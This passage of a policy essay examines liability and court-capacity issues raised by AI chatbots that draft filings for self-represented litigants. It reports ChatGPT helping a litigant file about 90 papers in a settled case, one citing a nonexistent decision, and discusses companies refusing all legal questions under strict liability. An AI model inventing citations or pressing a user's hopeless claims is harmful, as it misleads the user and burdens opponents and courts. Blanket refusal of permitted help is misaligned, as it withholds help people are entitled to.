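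An AI company's terms of use cannot bind an opponent like Nippon, which never agreed to them. But companies usually owe fewer duties to strangers than to customers. American litigants generally pay their own lawyers even when they win. An opponent can ask the judge to make the user pay, but the user often has no money, so suing the AI company is attractive whether or not it is the right defendant.

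The costs to opponents could grow. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, which advises businesses, warns in *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts* that baseless cases may now survive initial screening and take longer to defeat. Shah and Levy's data do not show cases lasting longer so far, but they do show more activity in each case.

Patrick Schiltz, the Minnesota judge who ordered a litigant's filings shredded, called the surge in AI-assisted cases "an existential threat to the federal courts," ArentFox Schiff reports. But courts have no practical way to recover their own costs. A judge cannot sue OpenAI for the hours that staff spend on 90 filings, and Rule 11 penalties generally fall on the people who sign, file or argue a paper. Federal courts do have inherent power, which Nippon cites, to discipline people who practice law before them without a license, but extending it to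 a software company would be a large step.

### DoNotPay and the limits of advertising law

The clearest penalty against an AI legal service so far concerned its advertising. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, issued an order against DoNotPay, a company that sold what it called a robot lawyer. The law firm Dechert reports that DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and stop claiming that its service "operates like a human lawyer" in writing demand letters and starting small claims cases. The FTC had alleged that the company never tested whether its service matched a lawyer's work.

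This approach avoids most of the problems in Nippon's case. The FTC had to prove only that customers would be misled, not that software practices law or that anyone's filing harmed an opponent. But the rule does little about a chatbot that drafts motions if the company behind it makes no misleading claims. OpenAI tells its users that ChatGPT is not a substitute for a professional, so an order like the one against DoNotPay would change little about how ChatGPT responds to them.

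### Bills on chatbots that give professional advice

New York considered a much broader rule. As introduced in April 2025, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) would have made companies liable if their chatbots gave any "substantive response, information, or advice" that only a licensed professional may give, whether in law, medicine or another covered profession. Telling users they were talking to a machine would not have been a defense. Any person could have sued for actual damages, not just users, so a company in Nippon's position could have tried to bring a suit.

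In its *AI No. 1 Memo in Support S7263 A6545* (2026), the New York State Bar Association's committee on AI supported the bill, subject to changes, as a way to stop AI systems from impersonating professionals. Critics replied that the bill went far beyond impersonation. Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (March 2026) objected that courts would have to guess where lawful information ended and illegal practice began. The Business Council of New York State, the state's main business lobby, made a similar argument in *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* and wanted the bill to cover only systems that present themselves as licensed professionals.

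In May 2026 the New York State Senate amended the bill in roughly that way. The bill now forbids companies from knowingly letting their chatbots impersonate a real or fictitious professional. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $15,000 a day, and a company is not liable if the user deliberately bypassed its safeguards. The amended bill probably would not have applied to Dela Torre's conversations, because Nippon does not allege that ChatGPT claimed to be a lawyer.

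| Measure | What it would do about legal advice | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York S7263 | Ban impersonation of lawyers (originally, ban substantive advice) | In the Senate Rules Committee since June 5, 2026 |
| New Hampshire SB640 | Restrict AI in services that need a professional license | Passed the Senate in March 2026, rejected by the House in May |
| Virginia HB 669 | Ban responses that amount to unlicensed practice and allow private suits | Tabled in committee |
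| Federal CHATBOT Act | Have the FTC regulate chatbots and allow private suits | Introduced in the House, prospects uncertain |

LegiScan's *NY S07263* records no floor vote on the New York bill, which will lapse at the end of 2026 unless both chambers pass it. The New Hampshire General Court's *SB640-FN* (2026) and LegiScan's *NH SB640* (2026) give the history of the New Hampshire bill. Dechert describes the Virginia bill, and O'Neal describes the federal one.

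States have moved faster on other chatbot risks. Nevada, Illinois and Tennessee restrict AI in mental health care, according to Dechert. Marc Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that New York's governor signed a law in October 2026 on companion chatbots that protects children under 18. He also reports that eight states sued OpenAI that month, alleging that it harmed children and deceived adults. Neither the law nor his account of the suit deals with legal advice. Some legislators prefer warnings to bans. Gluck and Fryc's tracker of chatbot bills has a separate category for mandatory disclaimers on legal, financial and medical advice.

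### What providers say and sell

Nippon says OpenAI changed its policies on October 29, 2025 to forbid using ChatGPT to provide tailored legal advice. Stanford Law School dates a similar change to October 2024. Dela Torre started in January 2025, so if the earlier date is right, the rule was already in force when ChatGPT allegedly helped her. Most of the filings that Nippon dates would have come before the change if it happened in October 2025.

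OpenAI's policy restricts users more than it restricts the model. O'Neal notes that people can still get ChatGPT to produce legal work. Stanford Law School dismisses such terms as disclaimers that shift blame without changing the system. That criticism is fair, since ChatGPT helps users break the rule, but warnings can still matter in court. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued because ChatGPT had invented an accusation of embezzlement against him. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because it had warned the reader that ChatGPT's answers could be wrong.

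OpenAI also hosts products for the people its policy discourages. Courtroom5, a company that sells litigation tools to people without lawyers, offers a free app inside ChatGPT. Co-founder Ebron (2026) writes in *Courtroom5 Launches ChatGPT Enterprise Plugin to Help People Facing Court* that the app asks users what happened, suggests claims that may apply, works out deadlines and recommends next steps. The deadline calculator initially covers the 15 states with the most civil litigation. Courtroom5's website also states that the company does not provide legal advice, but users can now learn little from that phrase about what the product does.

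Ebron reports that the company has helped more than 12,000 people prepare more than 250,000 court documents, or about 20 each. It has published no comparison showing whether its users do better in court. Many chatbots can search the web, but that does not stop them from drafting hopeless motions.

### Safeguards that could have helped

A company could check citations against a database of court decisions before the user sees them. This would have caught *Carr v. Gateway* in Dela Torre's case, because the reference leads to an unrelated case about overtime pay. Free databases have gaps, so the software should mark citations it can't find as unverified rather than delete them. The check is inexpensive, and there seems to be little reason for a chatbot that drafts court papers to omit it. But it would have saved Nippon very little, because the complaint identifies only one false citation among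 about 90 filings.

A chatbot could address the larger problem by asking, before it drafts a complaint or motion, whether a court has already decided the dispute, whether the user has signed a settlement, and when each event happened, so that it can check deadlines. The tests on Chinese civil cases suggest that a standing instruction to ask such questions would help.

Dela Torre had already told ChatGPT that she had settled and that the case was closed, so asking would not have been enough. The model also needed to act on what she said. It could have explained what "with prejudice" means, listed the few grounds for reopening a case and pointed out that the rule on misconduct did not cover pressure from her own lawyer. It could also have declined to judge her lawyer's motives from one letter and suggested that she get another lawyer's opinion.

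As another safeguard, a chatbot that has drafted ten motions in one case could tell the user that judges restrict people who file too many, and ask what the next motion adds. The company would have to keep track of the user's case, which raises privacy concerns. Nippon's theory could also discourage this safeguard, because if monitoring conversations gives a company the knowledge that makes it liable, its safest course is to monitor less. A court or legislature could avoid this problem by deciding that safety monitoring alone does not prove knowledge.

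AI companies could easily refer users to legal aid, but affordable lawyers are so scarce that many users would end up on a waiting list. A general reminder to see a lawyer mainly protects the company. Referrals would be most useful when they include a local phone number and when the matter is urgent, such as an eviction hearing next week.

### What liability could take away

The main argument against liability is that companies might stop answering legal questions. A company earns little from each user, but under a strict rule it would pay for every harmful filing. Suppose that 1,000 people each get legal help worth $200 from a chatbot, that the company earns $2 per user, and that ten of the users file baseless papers that cost their opponents $5,000 each. The users gain $200,000, the opponents lose $50,000 and the company earns $2,000. If the company had to pay for the opponents' losses,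 it would lose $48,000, so it would probably refuse to help anyone.

If AI companies blocked legal questions, the loss would fall mostly on people who have no alternative. A law firm would still have professional research tools under its own contract, while a warehouse worker without a lawyer would again have only the court's blank form. The original New York bill carried this risk because blocking every question about an eviction would have been safer for a company than deciding which answers a court might consider the practice of law.

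This argument works against strict liability, but not against every kind. Under an ordinary negligence rule, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Judges sometimes express this as a comparison between the cost of a precaution, *B*, and the harm it would be expected to prevent, which is the probability of the harm, *P*, times its size, *L*:

$$B < P \times L$$

In the example, the expected harm is $50 per user. If a safeguard costs $1 per user and prevents half of that harm, the company should add it, because it prevents $25 of harm per user. Refusing all legal questions would prevent the full $50 but cost users $200 each in lost help, so negligence law would not require it. After adding the safeguard, the company would still earn $1,000 and would have no reason to withdraw. The opponents would bear the remaining $25,000 of harm, as they do now when a self-represented litigant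 cannot pay.

Real numbers would be harder to find, and some of what users gain, their opponents lose. But the comparison suggests that a company that lets its chatbot draft court papers should check that the cases it cites exist, ask the user about past judgments, and warn her if one is likely to end her case. If she reads that warning and files anyway, the responsibility should be hers.

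## How much litigation courts can absorb

Courts cannot hire more judges when more people sue, because Congress sets the number of federal judgeships. Federal courts must also hear every case that the law lets people bring. Through 2025 they handled the extra self-represented cases without slowing down, probably because presidents and the Senate filled dozens of empty seats in the same years. By mid-2026 few seats were still empty, and total filings were rising fast.

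### The number of judges and the backlog

Federal trial courts had 677 judgeships in June 2026, the same number as five years earlier (U.S. Courts, *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile*, 2026). Congress last passed a comprehensive expansion in 1990, adding 85 judgeships (Washington Examiner, *Judiciary leaders ask Congress to create new judgeships after Biden vetoed bill*). Trial court filings grew 37% from then to the end of fiscal year 2025 (U.S. Courts, *The Courts and Congress*, 2025), while the number of trial judgeships has grown only about 4% since 1991 (U.S. Courts, *Courts Need More Judgeships, Judge Tells Congress*, 2025).

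Congress came close to changing this in 2024, when both houses passed the JUDGES Act, a bill to add 66 trial judgeships over ten years. The Judicial Conference of the United States (2024), which makes policy for the federal courts, wrote to President Biden on December 16, "We need judges now." He vetoed the bill a week later. Supporters reintroduced it in 2025, and the House Judiciary Committee approved it that March, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recommendation for New U.S. Circuit and District Court Judgeships* (2025). The Judicial Conference has since raised its request to 69 new trial judgeships, which would increase the current number by about 10%. The Federal Bar Association's *Government Relations Update* (2025) reports that the sponsor planned to amend the bill to match.

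A rival bill would create 64 judgeships starting in 2029, after the current presidential term. Congress Docket's *JUDGES Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action on it since its introduction. The main obstacle, as the later start date suggests, is that each party wants its own president to fill the seats. Neither bill had added a judgeship by June 2026, and both lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

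Courts can hire law clerks and staff attorneys without a new judgeship, but only if they have the money. In September 2025, U.S. Courts warned that the judiciary's funding shortfalls could get worse.

In the year to June 2026, the trial courts received 458,756 cases and closed 393,654, leaving 573,133 pending, about 12% more than a year earlier. Self-represented lawsuits probably caused only a small part of that increase. Petitions from people in immigration detention rose by more than 8,500% between March 2025 and March 2026, according to TRAC's *Civil Filings for March 2026* (2026), and prisoner petitions, which include them, made up 30% of all civil filings in the year to June.

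The best-known backlog figure, which people often misuse, is the 346% rise in civil cases pending for more than three years, from 18,280 in 2004 to 81,617 in 2024. Saxena (2026), in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*, reports that Shlomo Klapper, whose company sells an AI clerk to judges, gave this figure as the growth in all federal filings. Even when cited correctly, the figure mostly reflects mass litigation. U.S. Courts' *CJRA Table 3* (2026) lists 85,476 civil cases pending for more than three years in March 2026. Of these, 52,660 were in the Third Circuit, where tens of thousands of people are suing Johnson & Johnson over talcum powder in a single New Jersey court.

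### Why a small increase could cause long delays

A simple queue shows why judges worry about modest growth. Suppose that work arrives at an average rate *L* and a judge can handle it at an average rate *M*. If the arrivals and the time each task takes both vary at random, the average time a task spends in the system, including the wait, is

$$\text{average time} = \frac{1}{M - L}$$

When work arrives at 90% of the rate the judge can handle, *L* is 0.9*M* and the average time is 10/*M*. With 5% more work, *L* rises to 0.945*M* and the average time to about 18/*M*. For a judge who can decide ten motions a week, the average motion would take 1.8 weeks instead of one.

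| Share of capacity in use | Average time | Average time with 5% more work |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5/*M* | 2.7/*M* |
| 80% | 5/*M* | 6.3/*M* |
| 90% | 10/*M* | 18/*M* |
| 95% | 20/*M* | 400/*M* |

A 5% increase in work is realistic, because the 18,280 additional self-represented cases in fiscal year 2025 come to 27 per judgeship, compared with 571 filings of all kinds per judgeship in the year to June 2025. By the same formula, if Congress then added enough judges to raise capacity by 10%, the average time would fall from 18/*M* to about 6.5/*M*.

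The queue is only an illustration. Nobody knows how close federal judges are to capacity, and they do not handle tasks strictly in order. Much of a lawsuit's length comes from deadlines and waiting for the parties, which extra filings do not necessarily affect.

### Why cases have not taken longer

Shah and Levy found that self-represented cases filed up to 2025 ended about as quickly as those filed before the pandemic. This suggests that courts were not close to capacity, since the extra cases should otherwise have caused delays.

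One explanation, which the judiciary's statistics support, is that the courts had spare capacity. The table uses weighted filings, which count demanding cases more heavily than simple ones. Its last two columns are calculated from the number of months judgeships were vacant.

| Year to June | Weighted filings per judgeship | Average number of empty seats | Weighted filings per filled seat |
|---|---|---|---|
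| 2022 | 501 | 75 | 563 |
| 2023 | 503 | 68 | 559 |
| 2024 | 554 | 47 | 595 |
| 2025 | 511 | 35 | 538 |
| 2026 | 584 | 22 | 603 |

The workload per sitting judge was slightly lower in the year to June 2025 than three years earlier, even though self-represented cases had nearly doubled. The number of filled seats had grown by about 7%, and other filings had fallen. The real gain in capacity was somewhat smaller, because many judges who give up their seats keep hearing cases as semi-retired senior judges, so a vacant seat does not always mean that a judge has stopped working.

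Each case now brings more filings and judges' time is limited, so they may also be giving each filing less attention. Justice Griffin in British Columbia has said judges sometimes must explain less. If federal judges are doing this, their orders in self-represented cases should be getting shorter, and appeals courts may be reversing more of them. Researchers could check both in public records.

Some of the work may have moved to staff attorneys, law clerks and magistrate judges, who assist the district judges. Between September 2025 and March 2026, the number of motions left undecided for more than six months rose 9.9% for magistrate judges and 2.3% for district judges, according to U.S. Courts' *CJRA Table 1* (2026). This is weak evidence, because the increase for magistrate judges was only 48 motions.

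Finally, the delay may not have appeared yet. Activity within self-represented cases rose only in 2025, and Shah and Levy's data end that December. In the queue above, a judge working near capacity could take a year or more to fall fully behind. Work per filled seat jumped 12% in the year to June 2026, as the table shows, which is a reason to expect delays soon. Detention petitions are urgent, so judges will tend to handle them before other civil cases. If self-represented cases start to take longer, researchers will have to separate the effect of AI from that of immigration policy.

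### Magistrate judges, fees and legal aid

Shah and Levy suggest sending more simple cases to magistrate judges or to a special screening process. Appointing more magistrate judges is the quickest way to add decision-makers, because the Judicial Conference sets their number and needs funding but not a new law. But a magistrate judge can decide a whole civil case only if both sides agree. Otherwise the magistrate judge recommends a result on the main motions, and a district judge may have to consider the same issues again. A bill that the judiciary sent to Congress in September 2025 would let magistrate judges handle more misdemeanors, which would do little for civil cases.

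Early screening of self-represented complaints is promising but untested. A staff attorney could read each new complaint in its first week and pick out those that need a quick hearing, a volunteer lawyer or an early dismissal. Courts would have to pay these attorneys, and a wrong first impression could hurt a litigant throughout the case. Shah and Levy also raise the possibility of a new lower court that would sort the simplest cases mostly with AI. That would save far more of judges' time, but people without lawyers would bear nearly all the risk of its mistakes.

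Higher fees would work faster. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 cases in which officials or credible outsiders blamed AI for a surge in demand for public services. They conclude that fees, in-person appointments and limits on the number of requests are quick to introduce and have worked in earlier surges, but warn that these measures mostly deter poorer people and those with weak digital skills.

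A higher filing fee would be a poor way to reduce the load on federal courts. It would not affect plaintiffs with fee waivers or limit motions within a case, and it would most burden people who earn slightly too much for a waiver, such as a fired warehouse worker who has just found a new job.

The evidence for legal aid is better than the evidence for courts' self-help services. Having a lawyer helped tenants keep their homes in the Massachusetts experiment, while self-help services have made no clear difference to win rates. Lawyers are the most expensive option per person, but an hour of advice before filing could keep some hopeless cases out of court, though some people will ignore the advice, as Graciela Dela Torre did.

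### The Los Angeles eviction trials

Researchers are testing simpler procedures that could help both litigants and courts. Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* describes a project with the Los Angeles Superior Court, the largest trial court in the country. In 2023, nearly 92% of landlords in the court's eviction cases had lawyers, compared with about 14% of tenants. More than half of the tenants never filed an answer, and about a third of cases ended in a default judgment.

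The Stanford team is already running a randomized trial of a new notice system, which combines redesigned paper notices with text-message reminders and free online access to court documents. It is also developing three other tools to test:

- an AI tool that helps court staff find legal errors in a landlord's request for a default judgment before the court grants it
- an AI tool that asks litigants about their situation and refers them to suitable legal help
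- an online system for settling disputes, built with the American Arbitration Association

The researchers plan to measure participation and outcomes, which in an eviction case would mean whether the tenant answers the complaint and how the case ends. Random assignment matters because tenants who seek help probably differ from those who don't.

If the new notices prevented defaults, they would create more work for the court. About 333 of every 1,000 eviction cases now end in default. Preventing a quarter of those defaults would leave about 83 more cases needing a hearing or a settlement. The trials of these tools would be more useful to other courts if they also measured how many hours of judges' and clerks' time each tool adds or saves.

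### AI in judges' chambers

If AI makes it faster to write motions, it might also make it faster to decide them. Shah and Levy think courts are missing this chance because Judicial Conference guidance prohibits federal judges from drafting opinions with AI, but that description of the guidance seems too strong. The judiciary issued interim guidance in July 2025, and Robert Conrad, who directs the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, summarized it in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley that October. According to Conrad, it allows judges and staff to use and experiment with AI, but cautions them against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, and tells them to check the results. A judge who reworks a first draft written by AI would be taking a risk but would not clearly be breaking a rule.

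Little is known about how much judges use AI. At the Stanford conference that Saxena covered, law professor Harry Surden said that over 60% of federal judges have used it at least once in their work, which could mean anything from one search to daily drafting. Yvonne Campos, a judge in San Diego, said that only 10% to 12% of the 135 judges surveyed in her county replied, or about 15 people. Some of them had stopped using AI after it gave them wrong information.

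The most closely watched test is in Los Angeles, where the Superior Court began a pilot of Learned Hand, the AI clerk from Klapper's company, in February 2026. It combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* reports that six judges and their research attorneys use it for research, summarizing motions and helping to draft tentative rulings. The contract is worth about $314,000, or roughly $52,000 per judge. Riverside County is trying the same tool for $10,000, mainly to draft research memos.

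The court reviews the tool every quarter, but neither the court nor the company has published results on its accuracy. A court spokesperson said the tests use motions that judges have already decided and real use is months or years away. But the contract permits tests on live cases, and both courts refused to say whether litigants know about them. The courts' policies require a judge to disclose AI use only if AI wrote the entire document.

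One Los Angeles judge, speaking anonymously about a possible use of AI in criminal cases, feared that courts would "get stuck to that initial analysis." The same could happen in civil cases, where self-represented people would be especially exposed because they may not know how to point out an error in a tentative ruling. The US Senate has already investigated federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey over AI-drafted decisions with serious factual errors.

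A good way to test such a tool is to run it on motions that judges have already decided. The court could give experienced lawyers pairs of rulings, one by a judge and one by the AI, without telling them which is which, and publish how often the judges and the AI misstate the facts or the law. The test should include many motions by self-represented people, since a tool that works well on lawyers' tidy briefs may miss a good argument in a rambling one. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Martin and Ho, 2026) proposes a secure system, run by the judiciary, in which judges could test advanced models. That would make courts less dependent on vendors' own tests.

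AI is the only response that could add capacity as fast as filings are growing. But judges save less time if they check AI drafts properly, so the largest time savings would come with the largest risk. Courts could start with tasks where errors are easy to catch, such as checking citations or listing which of forty motions repeat an earlier request.

### More filing by everyone

Self-represented litigants are only one source of new work for courts. Cases handled by lawyers also have more docket entries than before, and Shah and Levy warn of an arms race in which each side files more because the other does. They also expect federal agencies to struggle to scale up their responses to AI-drafted lawsuits. That is less certain, because government lawyers can use AI as well.

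Companies that sue in bulk may gain even more. Jason Tashea argues in his Georgetown Law response that a handful of companies bring most predatory debt-collection suits and aim to win by default, and that some corporate filers already use AI. Cheaper drafting makes smaller debts worth suing over. Suppose a company pays a $75 court fee and $75 for drafting, and expects to collect half of each debt. It will sue over debts above $300. If AI cuts the drafting cost to $15, that threshold falls to $180.

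Suits that end in default take little of a judge's time, so thousands more of them may barely add to a court's workload. The people being sued bear the cost, and some of them may not owe the money. If chatbots help those people respond, the court will have to hear cases that it used to close automatically. Higher fees might be better aimed at companies that file in bulk than at individuals. For example, a state could charge more for each suit after a company's first thousand in a year.

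The pressure also extends beyond courts. Schmitz and colleagues report that some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blame AI for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. In the United Kingdom, many public bodies describe similar problems:

- Newport City Council in Wales told Thomas (2026), in *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload*, that its "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints is still growing.
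- Most complaints to local authorities are now up to ten times as long as before, and one ran to about 200 pages, according to a lawyers' group quoted in a Guardian report that 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026) summarizes in Chinese.
- The Housing Ombudsman received just over 7,000 complaints in 2025, up from 2,600 in 2022, according to Сизов (2026), in *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами*, a Ukrainian summary of a TechCrunch report.

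TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'* reports that staff are dealing with this without extra money. Some bodies have set word limits or require a fixed form, and Wiltshire Council is considering using AI to summarize long emails and draft first replies.

These reports do not show how much of the work AI caused. In 2023 the government began a campaign telling social housing tenants how to complain, which probably explains part of the Housing Ombudsman's increase. Transport for London received a record 4,769 information requests in 2025–26, but that was only 5% above its previous peak. Schmitz and colleagues also make no causal claim, and they included only surges that someone had already blamed on AI. Of those surges, 90% involved longer or more complex requests, while 60% involved more requests. A word limit may therefore help more than a fee, and it does not prevent anyone from making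 a request.

### Burden or unmet need

Shah and Levy describe the new cases as a burden on courts. Tashea objects that this blames people for using the only help they can afford. He thinks economic hardship and weaker federal enforcement may have given more people a reason to sue. Some of the need may also have existed before and only now become visible. Freedman (2026) argues in *Drowning in slop* that modern states rely on difficult procedures, often deliberately, to keep demand down, and that AI removes the difficulty.

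Both descriptions can be true of the same lawsuit. In the queue at 90% load, one additional case spends an average of 10/*M* in the system. But it also makes others wait, and the total time that everyone spends in the system rises by

$$\frac{M}{(M-L)^2} = \frac{100}{M}$$

so nine tenths of the delay falls on other people. For the judge who decides ten motions a week, one more motion takes a week itself and costs the others nine weeks between them. This is equally true of a strong claim and a hopeless one. The people who wait may include other self-represented litigants with urgent cases, so calling the extra work a burden does not have to mean siding with companies or judges.

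The dispute matters most for how quickly AI legal help should spread. If most of the added claims are weak, it makes sense to hold back tools that produce filings until courts can screen filings better. If most are sound, slowing the tools would only hide the need for legal help again, and it would be better to reduce court delays with more judges, staff and legal aid. The evidence is mixed, since self-represented people still rarely win but the added cases seem to settle at least as often as earlier ones did.

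Governments have limited control over how fast people adopt AI tools. Freedman reports that 63% of people in Britain had used ChatGPT or a competitor by May 2026, and courts cannot limit the use of general chatbots. But courts, legal aid groups and legislatures can decide how fast to expand official tools and what to require of commercial ones. They have good reason to move quickly with tools that tell people whether they have a case, which can save court time, and with tools that help tenants and debtors answer lawsuits already filed against them, which let people defend their homes and wages.

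Courts should be more cautious with tools that draft motion after motion, because these can increase the court's workload without raising any new claims. A court could offer such a tool in a few counties first and track how long people there wait for a ruling. If waits grow, it should hire more staff before offering the tool to more people.
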